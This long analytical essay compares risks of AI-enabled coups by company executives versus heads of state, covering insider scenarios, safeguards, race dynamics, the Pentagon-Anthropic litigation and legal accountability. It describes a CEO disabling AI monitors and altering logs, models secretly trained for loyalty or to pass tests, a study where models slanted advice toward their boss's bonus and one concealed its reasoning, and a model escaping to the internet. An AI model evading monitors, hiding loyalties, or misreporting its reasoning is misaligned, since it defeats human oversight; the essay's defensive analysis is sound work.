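An unrestricted AI assistant that can do the training helps a chief executive more than it helps researchers, because they already have the skill and he doesn't. But he still needs other people's permission. In Kastner's scenario, the chief executive has such an assistant, but AI monitors watch the company's systems and alert human staff to suspicious activity. Someone has to switch off some of those monitors, alter logs, and open databases and computing clusters. The chief executive spends a month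 quietly collecting administrative permissions. He gets the rest from a few submissive employees by telling them that he is secretly investigating insider threats, which they find believable because the company recently discovered Chinese spies.

Those employees don't have to know about the plot, so the chief executive doesn't have to trust them with it, though any of them could still report his request as odd. AI may therefore replace technical accomplices well before it replaces the people who control access. A lone security employee could also use an AI assistant to do the training work he can't do himself, but he would still need computing power and some way to profit from the result.

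An AI assistant could also refuse to help or leave a record of what its user asked for. A plotter would want one that did neither, but even an ordinary assistant may be slightly biased towards whoever it reports to. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, asked eight models to advise a fictional company on its spending. The company's chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In some trials the company was about to miss this target by $30,000, and in others it was about to reach it. So and Imas told each model to be objective, and told it that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

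When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget, on average. The increase was 3.5 percentage points for models reporting to the board and 4.3 for those reporting to the auditor. So and Imas found no such effect when the spending couldn't affect the bonus. In a follow-up with four models that reported to the chief executive, the increase was 12.2 points when the bonus was his and 4.2 when it was another executive's.

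The evidence is modest. The difference between reporting to the chief executive and reporting to the auditor was not statistically significant by the usual standard, although the difference between the chief executive and the board and auditor combined was significant on a one-sided test. Three of the eight models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed no significant increase when reporting to the chief executive. All eight are now old, and So and Imas chose them partly because they expected the models to respond differently. A model that slants its advice to protect a bonus may still refuse to help with a coup. Still, the experiment suggests that a chief executive could get slightly biased advice from his AI assistants without tampering with them or even asking for it.

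In its reasoning, one of the models calculated that a cut would secure the bonus and wrote that the bonus should not be the main reason for the decision. It then recommended the cut to the chief executive without mentioning either point. Anyone checking whether an assistant favours its boss should therefore read its reasoning as well as its advice.

### Safeguards for each candidate

Ordinary security works best against a lone employee. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned that someone could swap the real model for a disloyal one. Fingerprints and two-person approval would make this difficult, because a lone employee has no authority over the second approver and would struggle to explain why he needed to avoid the check.

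A board is poorly placed to catch a group of researchers. Directors see summaries and test results, which would look normal if the researchers had trained the model to pass the tests. Separate teams and hidden tests are more useful. The company should also compare the computing power each team used with the training stages it reported, although a short extra stage might be too small to stand out.

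Rules that apply only to staff do not restrain the chief executive. Kastner proposes "least privilege", under which everyone, including the chief executive, gets only the access their job requires. The company could also alert a director whenever an executive gains new permissions or someone switches off a monitor. If employees could check secret requests with that director, those whom the chief executive uses in Kastner's story might instead provide evidence against him. Kastner also suggests that no single person or AI should understand the whole monitoring system. In his story, the assistant that briefs the chief executive knows the company's systems so well that it can tell him where to attack them.

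Separating teams can make this problem worse. It stops researchers from training a model to pass the tests, but it also makes it harder for staff to tell each other about odd requests, while the chief executive can still deal with every team. In Kastner's scenario, poor communication between teams helps the chief executive. A company could keep its testing code secret from the people who train models while letting both teams see a shared record of who asked for access and who switched off a monitor.

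A group around the chief executive could defeat many of these measures. If the chief security officer and the head of alignment belong to it, they can approve each other's requests and satisfy a two-person rule. At least one approval for the most sensitive changes therefore has to come from someone the chief executive can't appoint, promote or dismiss. That person could be an embedded evaluator who answers to the board, as long as the group doesn't control the board too.

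## Judging whether competition selects power-seeking leaders

Safeguards against a company's leaders matter more if competition tends to put dangerous people in charge. One argument that it does is that bold leaders promise more, raise more money and release models sooner, while cautious leaders fall behind, sell their companies or resign. After a few years, the remaining leaders would be bolder on average than the original group, even if nobody's character had changed.

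Competition could quickly increase the share of bold founders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people found AI companies, 20 of them bold and 80 cautious. In each round of competition, a bold founder has an 80% chance of surviving and a cautious one has a 50% chance. After three rounds, about 10.2 bold founders (20 × 0.8³) and 10 cautious ones (80 × 0.5³) remain, so the bold share has grown from 20% to about 51%.

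This process selects for tolerance of risk, which is different from a desire for power. Someone might bet his company on a huge training run because he wants to cure diseases or get rich, while a person who wants to rule a country might be very patient. If the same share of bold and cautious founders want political power, competition doesn't change that share. Even if 20% of the bold and 5% of the cautious want it, the share of founders who want it rises only from 8% of those who started to just under 13% of the survivors.

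Boldness can also ruin a company. In the model from *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety move faster but risk a setback that hits only them. If each bold founder in the example also had a 40% chance per round of a ruinous accident, his chance of surviving the round would fall to 48%, and the share of cautious founders would grow. A catastrophe that hit every company equally would not increase their share.

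### What studies of chief executives have found

Research on ordinary companies supports parts of the argument. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, Malmendier and Tate (2008) studied large American companies between 1980 and 1994. They classed a chief executive as overconfident if he kept stock options until shortly before expiry when he could have cashed them in earlier at a good profit. Overconfident executives had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition than others did. If an ordinary chief executive had a 10% chance of buying a company in a given year, an overconfident one would have about a 15.5% chance. Share prices fell by 0.9% on average when overconfident executives announced a deal, compared with 0.12% for the rest. The measure of overconfidence is indirect, though, because an executive might keep his options to reassure investors.

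*It's All about Me* (Chatterjee and Hambrick, 2007) estimated the narcissism of 111 chief executives of computer companies from signs such as the size of the executive's photograph in the annual report and the pay gap between the chief executive and the next-best-paid executive. Companies with higher-scoring leaders made more and larger acquisitions and had more extreme results, but they did no better or worse on average. However, a large photograph might reflect the publicity department's taste, and an executive who wants attention doesn't necessarily want control.

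Taking risks can help someone reach the top even if it doesn't improve their average results. Suppose cautious managers always score 5, while bold ones are equally likely to score 10 or 0. Both average 5, but if three bold managers compete, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one scores 10 and beats every cautious manager. *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) uses a mathematical model of a promotion contest and finds that overconfident managers are more likely than others to win.

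Evidence from start-ups suggests that insisting on control is usually a handicap for founders, which counts against the idea that competition selects power-seeking leaders. *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (Wasserman, 2017) examined whether the founders of 6,130 American start-ups still controlled the board, the chief executive's job or both. Each additional level of control went with a valuation 17% to 22% lower, though this doesn't prove that control caused the difference. Founders who kept control of an enormous company, as at Meta, are exceptions, and they may have been able to demand it because their companies were so promising.

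None of these studies measured a desire for political power. They make it plausible that AI companies have unusually confident leaders, but they give little reason to think those leaders want to run a country.

### How a race makes any leader less careful

Competition can also produce recklessness without selecting for it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams that all have the same aims. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

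A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own skill or anyone else's. If one team reduces its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain from the cut is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or stay at full safety if that figure is above 1.

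The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these risks of disaster when μ is 1, so that dropping all precautions is worth as much as the largest possible difference in skill:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Every team knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
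| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams, more enmity between them, and more knowledge of the teams' skill all make a disaster more likely here. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and so does a leading team that sees a rival close behind. But when skill matters more and each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the danger because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

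The model leaves out a lot. Its teams choose once and can't negotiate, and, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, a disaster hurts them all equally. Secrecy may make companies that never talk less likely to race, but it may be worse for companies that have agreed to slow down, because they need to check on each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to hold back.

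A leader with no wish to rule could still take terrible risks because of enmity, the term e in the model. In 2017, OpenAI's founders feared that Hassabis would create an AI dictatorship. Someone who believes that about a rival has an e close to 1. If teams differed in enmity, those that feared their rivals most would probably cut safety further and win more often, so competition might select for distrust more than for ambition.

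*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also treats fear of being beaten as a main driver of the race. In its model, a catastrophe would hurt both sides whoever caused it, so the danger does little to discourage either from racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing serves a company's or a country's own interests, because the prize may be smaller than it looks and racing provokes opponents to race too. If that is right, leaders who race are making a mistake, and more of them would make it in an industry that selects for overconfidence.

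### Founders who left and promises that changed

Some cautious people in AI have started new companies instead of leaving the field. Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic as a more safety-focused company. In March 2023, Musk joined a public call for a pause and also started xAI. A founder who leaves to build a safer rival adds a competitor. In the model, with enmity at 1 and no knowledge of skill, going from two teams to three raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%, unless the newcomer changes how the others behave.

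Starting a rival also takes boldness, so the founders of safer companies aren't typical of people worried about AI. Others leave the industry or give up running a company. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* says that Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to focus on AGI and its governance. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped. In a passage quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), he explained that they fear less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, so the selection argument is itself their reason for staying.

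Changes to Anthropic's safety policy show the pressure on leaders who stay. The company used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that unilateral pledge, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The same founders ran the company before and after the change, so selection among leaders can't explain it. The race model fits better, because a company has less reason to stop when a rival would overtake it.

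Seven months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress so that safety work could catch up. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He said Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally, but limits on the pace of progress would need agreement among companies in democratic countries, and eventually with authoritarian governments. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, interpreted this dependence on others as an acknowledgement that safety concerns conflict with competition.

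Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither went as far as Amodei. Musk named no policy. Leaders give up very little by making such statements until they have to slow down while their rivals carry on.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since stopped or delayed some training. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company used AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted systems and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security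 concerns*. The pause is weak evidence of unusual caution, because a company that has just lost control of a model has strong reasons to stop training regardless of who leads it.

Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that Anthropic limited internal use of one model during testing and would try waiting 14 days before using more capable new models to help build their successors. But smaller research projects continued, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the measures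 as experiments, not permanent commitments.

### Restraint or self-interest?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which the company adopts responsible practices and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

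In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its practices. He thinks even the best of those practices are far from adequate, so spreading them does little to make up for pushing other companies to hurry. He does credit Anthropic with sometimes doing the right thing against its own interests.

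Other critics suspect that Amodei wants to slow his competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that his rules would burden new companies and protect established ones. His November proposal weakens this objection because it would apply only to frontier companies, but a newcomer would still face the rules just as it became a serious rival. The Tribune suspects that he is trying to pre-empt government regulation. That is hard to reconcile with his request for regulators who could block training, and for states to be free to go further than federal law.

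Outsiders can learn more from what a company gives up alone than from what it asks everyone to do. If time horizons double every four months, a company that delays by six weeks while its rivals keep going falls behind by a factor of about 1.3. That is a real sacrifice if leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But METR had found weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models at some kinds of task about twice as fast as a year before, so the company could slow down considerably and still move faster than it used to.

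Investors didn't obviously punish the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, though other news may have caused the rise. The company had nearly $250 billion in cash and its founders held most of the votes, so it could survive a pause that would ruin a start-up. Competition may therefore select less strongly against caution once a company is rich enough.

None of this shows whether a leader wants power. An agreed slowdown would tend to keep companies in their current order, so it would suit an ambitious leader whose company was ahead as well as a leader who was frightened.

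### Whether politics selects more strongly

A politician who reaches national office has usually survived more contests than an AI founder. With the same invented odds but six rounds instead of three, bold people would go from 20% of the starters to about 81% of the survivors. Real elections may favour boldness less than this, since voters sometimes prefer a reassuring candidate.

Elections also select for people who want office. Someone can lead an AI company because he is good at research or raising money, but hardly anyone becomes president without spending years seeking authority over a country. Most people who seek that authority will give it up when they lose an election, so wanting it is still very different from being willing to stage a coup.

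*The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism* (Watts et al., 2013) used experts' personality ratings of the 42 US presidents up to George W. Bush. As a group, the presidents scored higher than the general population on grandiose narcissism, which combines boldness with self-importance. Presidents with higher scores were more likely to win the popular vote and were better at persuading the public, but they were also more likely to behave unethically and face impeachment attempts. The experts already knew how each presidency had turned out, which may have biased their ratings, and the study didn't compare presidents with chief executives.

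Political careers also select for better qualities. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó et al., 2017) found that Swedish politicians scored higher than the people they represented on tests of intelligence and leadership. Parties can also watch a candidate for years and refuse to nominate someone they distrust. That protection weakens when a party depends on one popular leader to win seats.

The race also puts pressure on politicians. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Selection is therefore not a good reason to consider company leaders more power-seeking than heads of state,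 who have to want public power to get the job and face much the same temptation to race.

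## What governments and courts can do to executives and to heads of state

A government can search a company leader's offices, seize his computers and imprison him, which no board, investor or supplier can do. But a head of state controls many of the people who would use these powers, so the same powers may not protect a country from him.

### Powers over a company

The easiest power for a government to use is procurement, because it can stop buying from a company as any customer can. It can also forbid its contractors to use the company's products on government work. These measures could end an army's dependence on one company's AI, if the army can still manage without it, but the company would keep its models and computers.

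The Defense Production Act of 1950 goes further, letting the president put the government's orders ahead of other customers' and allocate scarce goods and services for national defence. No court has decided whether the Act could force a company to remove a model's restrictions. Wilfully disobeying an order under the Act is a crime punishable by at most a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

Export rules can stop a company from sending chips or model weights abroad, but they do much less to limit what a chief executive runs in his own data centre. Licensing could be more direct, because a regulator could refuse to approve a dangerous model. The United States has no federal licence for frontier models, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. China requires a security assessment before companies offer the public AI services that could shape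 opinion, but a licence for public release doesn't prevent private use.

A government might also seize a company. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike. Within two months, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to take them. A president who wanted to take over an AI company would probably need Congress to pass a law, and would have to pay the owners. Ordinary criminal law is the fastest tool against a plotter, because investigators with evidence of a crime need only a warrant to search a data centre and remove the machines. As with the suppliers, the main difficulty is getting that evidence.

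### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the US government used or threatened to use several of these powers against Anthropic. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms forbade the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with surveillance data.

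Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Dario Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government and its partners. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

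Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help. Hegseth then announced that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and wrote that the fate of the armed forces was not up to "unelected tech executives".

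Some agencies blocked Claude the same day. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic on 4 March, using a label it had never publicly given an American company, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). That morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said they were "very close".

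Hegseth had relied on two laws. One excludes a company from contracts for sensitive military information systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, could eventually lead to a ban across the civilian government. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts and sued in both on 9 March.

#### Two courts and two answers

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that it had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government's views, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. That law did not let Hegseth order defence contractors to stop all business with the company.

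Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation or hide backdoors in it. In court, the government backed away from this claim. Undisputed evidence showed that once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each model before installation.

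This evidence also matters for the coup scenarios. A chief executive with no access to an installed model couldn't order it to turn against the army. But he wouldn't need to if he had given it a secret loyalty during training, and the Pentagon's tests might not detect that loyalty. Michael's memo therefore described a possible danger but gave no evidence that Anthropic was creating it.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., deferred more to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the second law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage the military's access to AI during an active conflict to spare one company a financial loss. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

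Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) adds that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since her case concerned a different law. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

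On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before making the formal determination, so the reasons came after the conclusion (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to one, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

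#### Who has prevailed so far

The Pentagon has won the right to remove Claude and to keep contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but not the right to make Anthropic supply a model for surveillance or autonomous weapons. It never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Yet Freedom Bunker's *Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), relaying CNBC, notes that the military had used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Other parts of the government wanted Claude Mythos Preview for its ability to find security flaws.

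Anthropic kept its two restrictions and its chief executive, and it completed its record listing the day before Michael's interview. It might have done much worse without a quick court order. Lin's first order came four weeks after Trump's. The company told Lin that if the measures returned, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

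The dispute is only a partial test of how a government would treat an executive who was planning a coup. Anthropic was openly refusing to sell something, while planning a coup is a crime for which the government could arrest an executive if it had evidence. If the evidence were weaker, the September ruling would help the government, because it lets the Pentagon drop a supplier over a reasonable fear about its model without proving a bad motive.

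A president could use the same power to punish a company for refusing to help him. Mass surveillance and weapons that don't need soldiers would be useful in an executive coup, so Anthropic's restrictions on them might be a small check on a future president. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon's position that a supplier should not keep control over lawful military uses of a critical technology. This reflects a reasonable worry about unelected executives. But if the Pentagon replaces Anthropic with a supplier that accepts every lawful use, the remaining limits are the law and the government's willingness to obey it.

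### How China subdued Jack Ma

China has shown how quickly a state can act against a founder when courts don't obstruct it. On 24 October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba and the payments company Ant Group, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. The regulators summoned him nine days later. The next day, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's listing, which was due within two days and would have raised about $34 billion.

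Ma then disappeared from public view for almost three months. In April 2021, regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. They also made Ant restructure, and in January 2023 Ma gave up control of it, cutting his share of the votes from just over 50% to about 6%. China never announced criminal charges against him, and in February 2025 he sat in the front row at a meeting between Xi Jinping and business leaders.

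Ma's wealth, fame and payments service, which hundreds of millions of people used, did not protect him. His case is good evidence that a determined government can subdue a merely influential executive. It is weaker evidence about a leader with exclusive access to powerful AI, because Ma had nothing that the state couldn't take over. His company also needed regulators' permission to operate, and he wasn't trying to act in secret.

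A ruler who can easily remove a founder can also demand the founder's models. Chinese company leaders may therefore be less likely than American ones to seize power, but China's head of state is better placed to take exclusive access to the models for himself. This second risk is a reason not to give every government China's powers.

### Who can hold each of them accountable

The comparison looks different when the government wants to punish a person instead of a company. For an American company leader and a sitting US president, the main differences are these:

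| | Company leader | Sitting president |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability | Federal and state prosecutors can charge him while he runs the company | Justice Department policy forbids federal charges until he leaves office |
| Immunity | None for being an executive | Absolute for core powers, at least presumptive for other official acts, none for private acts |
| Pardon | A president can pardon his federal crimes | A successor can pardon him, and no court has decided whether he can pardon himself |
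| Civil suits | Shareholders, customers, rivals and governments can sue, depending on the harm | Nobody can win damages from him for official acts, but courts can block his officials |
| Removal | A majority of the board, unless he controls the votes | A House majority to impeach and two-thirds of the Senate to convict |
| Evidence | Subpoenas, search warrants and witnesses | The same tools, limited by executive privilege and by immunity for official acts |
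| Speed | Hours for a board, often years for a court | At least weeks for impeachment, years for a prosecution after he leaves |

#### Executives and the criminal law

An executive who hacks a government, lies to investors or attacks officials commits an ordinary crime. Some laws against overthrowing a government are harder to apply to him. Seditious conspiracy, which carries up to 20 years in prison, requires two or more people to agree to oppose the government by force, and a chief executive who plotted only with his AI would have no human co-conspirator. Prosecutors could charge him with insurrection, which one person can commit, but that would be difficult if he gained control through slanted advice and never used force.

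#### Directors, shareholders and donors

Directors and officers must act with care and put the company's interests ahead of their own. Directors of a Delaware company can be liable if they knowingly ignore signs of serious lawbreaking, and in 2023 a Delaware court extended this duty of oversight to officers. Shareholders usually have to sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. A public benefit purpose adds little, because only larger shareholders can enforce it. OpenAI is an exception, because two attorneys general can also act.

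Civil suits can succeed against very powerful people, but they can take years, and someone plotting to seize power could do a great deal in that time. A California jury found that Elon Musk had defrauded Twitter's shareholders by casting doubt on his 2022 agreement to buy the company. He was still asking an appeals court to overturn the verdict in November 2026, four years after the agreement, as Berg (2026) reports in *Musk Asks 9th Circ. To Toss Twitter Shareholder Fraud Verdict*.

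A court may also decide a case without ruling on whether the defendants did anything wrong. Musk sued OpenAI and its leaders, claiming that they had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he had donated money. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding two days later. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that the verdict form required jurors to stop once they had answered the question about time limits. They never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise, so the result doesn't show that the company behaved properly.

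Musk asked for a separate final judgment on these claims so that he could appeal immediately. When Mondaq's account appeared, some time after 10 August, the judge had not granted one and Musk had not appealed. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still going ahead, alongside court-ordered mediation. The judge had already expressed doubts about the antitrust claims because competition in AI was so intense.

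#### Regulators and fines

A regulator can investigate a company without waiting for an injured donor to sue. On 30 September 2026, Reuters reported that an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun weeks earlier. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and answer questions, which could reveal information that investors and suppliers never see. But an inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the FTC would normally have to win a case or negotiate a settlement to make a company change its conduct. The FTC is also less independent than it used to be, because Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025.

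The new AI laws rely mostly on fines. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate it could earn back the maximum fines quickly:

| Law | Maximum fine | Time to earn it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes | The state attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 8 to 23 minutes | The state attorney general |
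| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days | The European Commission |

Only the European fine is large enough to matter much to a frontier company. The Commission can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it from the European market. All three fines fall on the company, so a chief executive could break the rules and leave shareholders to pay. The transparency rules may be more useful than the penalties, because a false statement about safety could help prosecutors or shareholders start a fraud case, and employees with whistleblower protection can report it.

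#### Presidents and impeachment

In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers. They have at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and a prosecutor can overcome that presumption only by showing that the charge would not threaten the work of the presidency. They have no immunity for private acts.

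The ruling also generally bars prosecutors from asking a jury to examine a president's immune official acts to prove that he committed a private crime, and it bars courts from using his motives to decide whether an act was official. If a president ordered the Justice Department to drop an investigation into an AI model secretly loyal to him, the order could be immune even if he gave it to protect his own plot. Prosecutors might also be unable to use the order as evidence at a trial about the rest of the scheme.

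Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that a president who organised a military coup would be immune. Chief Justice John Roberts thought the dissenters' fears were out of proportion, but he did not explain how a court should treat that example. A later court might decide that staging a coup is a private act, or that prosecuting it wouldn't interfere with any legitimate work, but nobody, including a president considering a coup, can be confident of that in advance.

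Congress can remove a president for acts that courts can't punish. The House has impeached three presidents, one of them twice, and the Senate has convicted none of them. After Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021, the House impeached him within a week. The Senate voted in February, after he had left office, and the 57 votes to convict were ten fewer than necessary. A federal prosecutor charged him in 2023 over his attempt to overturn the 2020 election, but dropped the case after he won the presidency again in November 2024.

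### Are executives easier to punish?

American law makes it much easier to punish a company leader than a sitting president. Recent convictions don't show that courts elsewhere treat heads of state more gently once they have lost power:

| Person | What the court punished | From exposure or attempt to sentence | First sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Skilling, Enron | Fraud | Nearly 5 years | 24 years |
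| Elizabeth Holmes, Theranos | Fraud | 7 years | 11 years and 3 months |
| Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX | Fraud | 16 months | 25 years |
| Yoon Suk Yeol, president of South Korea | Insurrection | 14 months | Life |
| Jair Bolsonaro, president of Brazil | Attempted coup and related crimes | 32 months | 27 years and 3 months |

A prison sentence may later be shortened. A court cut Skilling's to 14 years, and Brazil's Congress passed a bill in December 2025 to shorten sentences like Bolsonaro's. The executives also committed different crimes from the presidents, so the length of their sentences is weak evidence of how a court would treat an executive who attempted a coup. The cases do show that a former president can go to prison, and that imprisoning one needn't take longer than punishing a business fraud.

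A South Korean bribery scandal allows a closer comparison. Lee Jae-yong, who led Samsung, bribed Park Geun-hye, then the country's president. Park received a 20-year sentence for bribery and abuse of power and spent nearly five years in prison. Lee's final sentence was two and a half years, and he served about 18 months. The courts punished the president more harshly than the businessman, though she had also committed other crimes.

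South Korea's constitution protects a sitting president from most prosecutions but, unlike US law, makes an exception for insurrection and treason. Investigators could therefore arrest Yoon in January 2025, six weeks after he declared martial law and while he was still president. His bodyguards turned them away on the first attempt. On the second, thousands of police came and most of the guards stood aside. Machines loyal only to the president might not have stood aside.

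Yoon's and Bolsonaro's plans failed because other people wouldn't cooperate. South Korean legislators got past soldiers to vote against martial law within hours, and the soldiers didn't fire on them. Bolsonaro's army and air force commanders said they had refused to join him. The courts could punish both men because their plans had already failed. An AI-enabled coup might not need that cooperation, so these convictions don't show how often courts would get the chance to punish its leaders.

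### When punishment comes too late

Someone who seizes a state can dismiss its judges. Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, closed Congress and purged the courts in April 1992 with the army's support, and he stayed in power for another eight years. A Peruvian court convicted him of human rights crimes in 2009, which it could do only because he had lost power.

A potential plotter can expect punishment only if he fails. Let q be the chance that his attempt succeeds, p the chance of punishment if it fails, B the value he places on ruling and C the harm the punishment would do him. On average, the attempt benefits him if qB is greater than (1 − q)pC, or equivalently, if B/C is greater than p(1 − q)/q.

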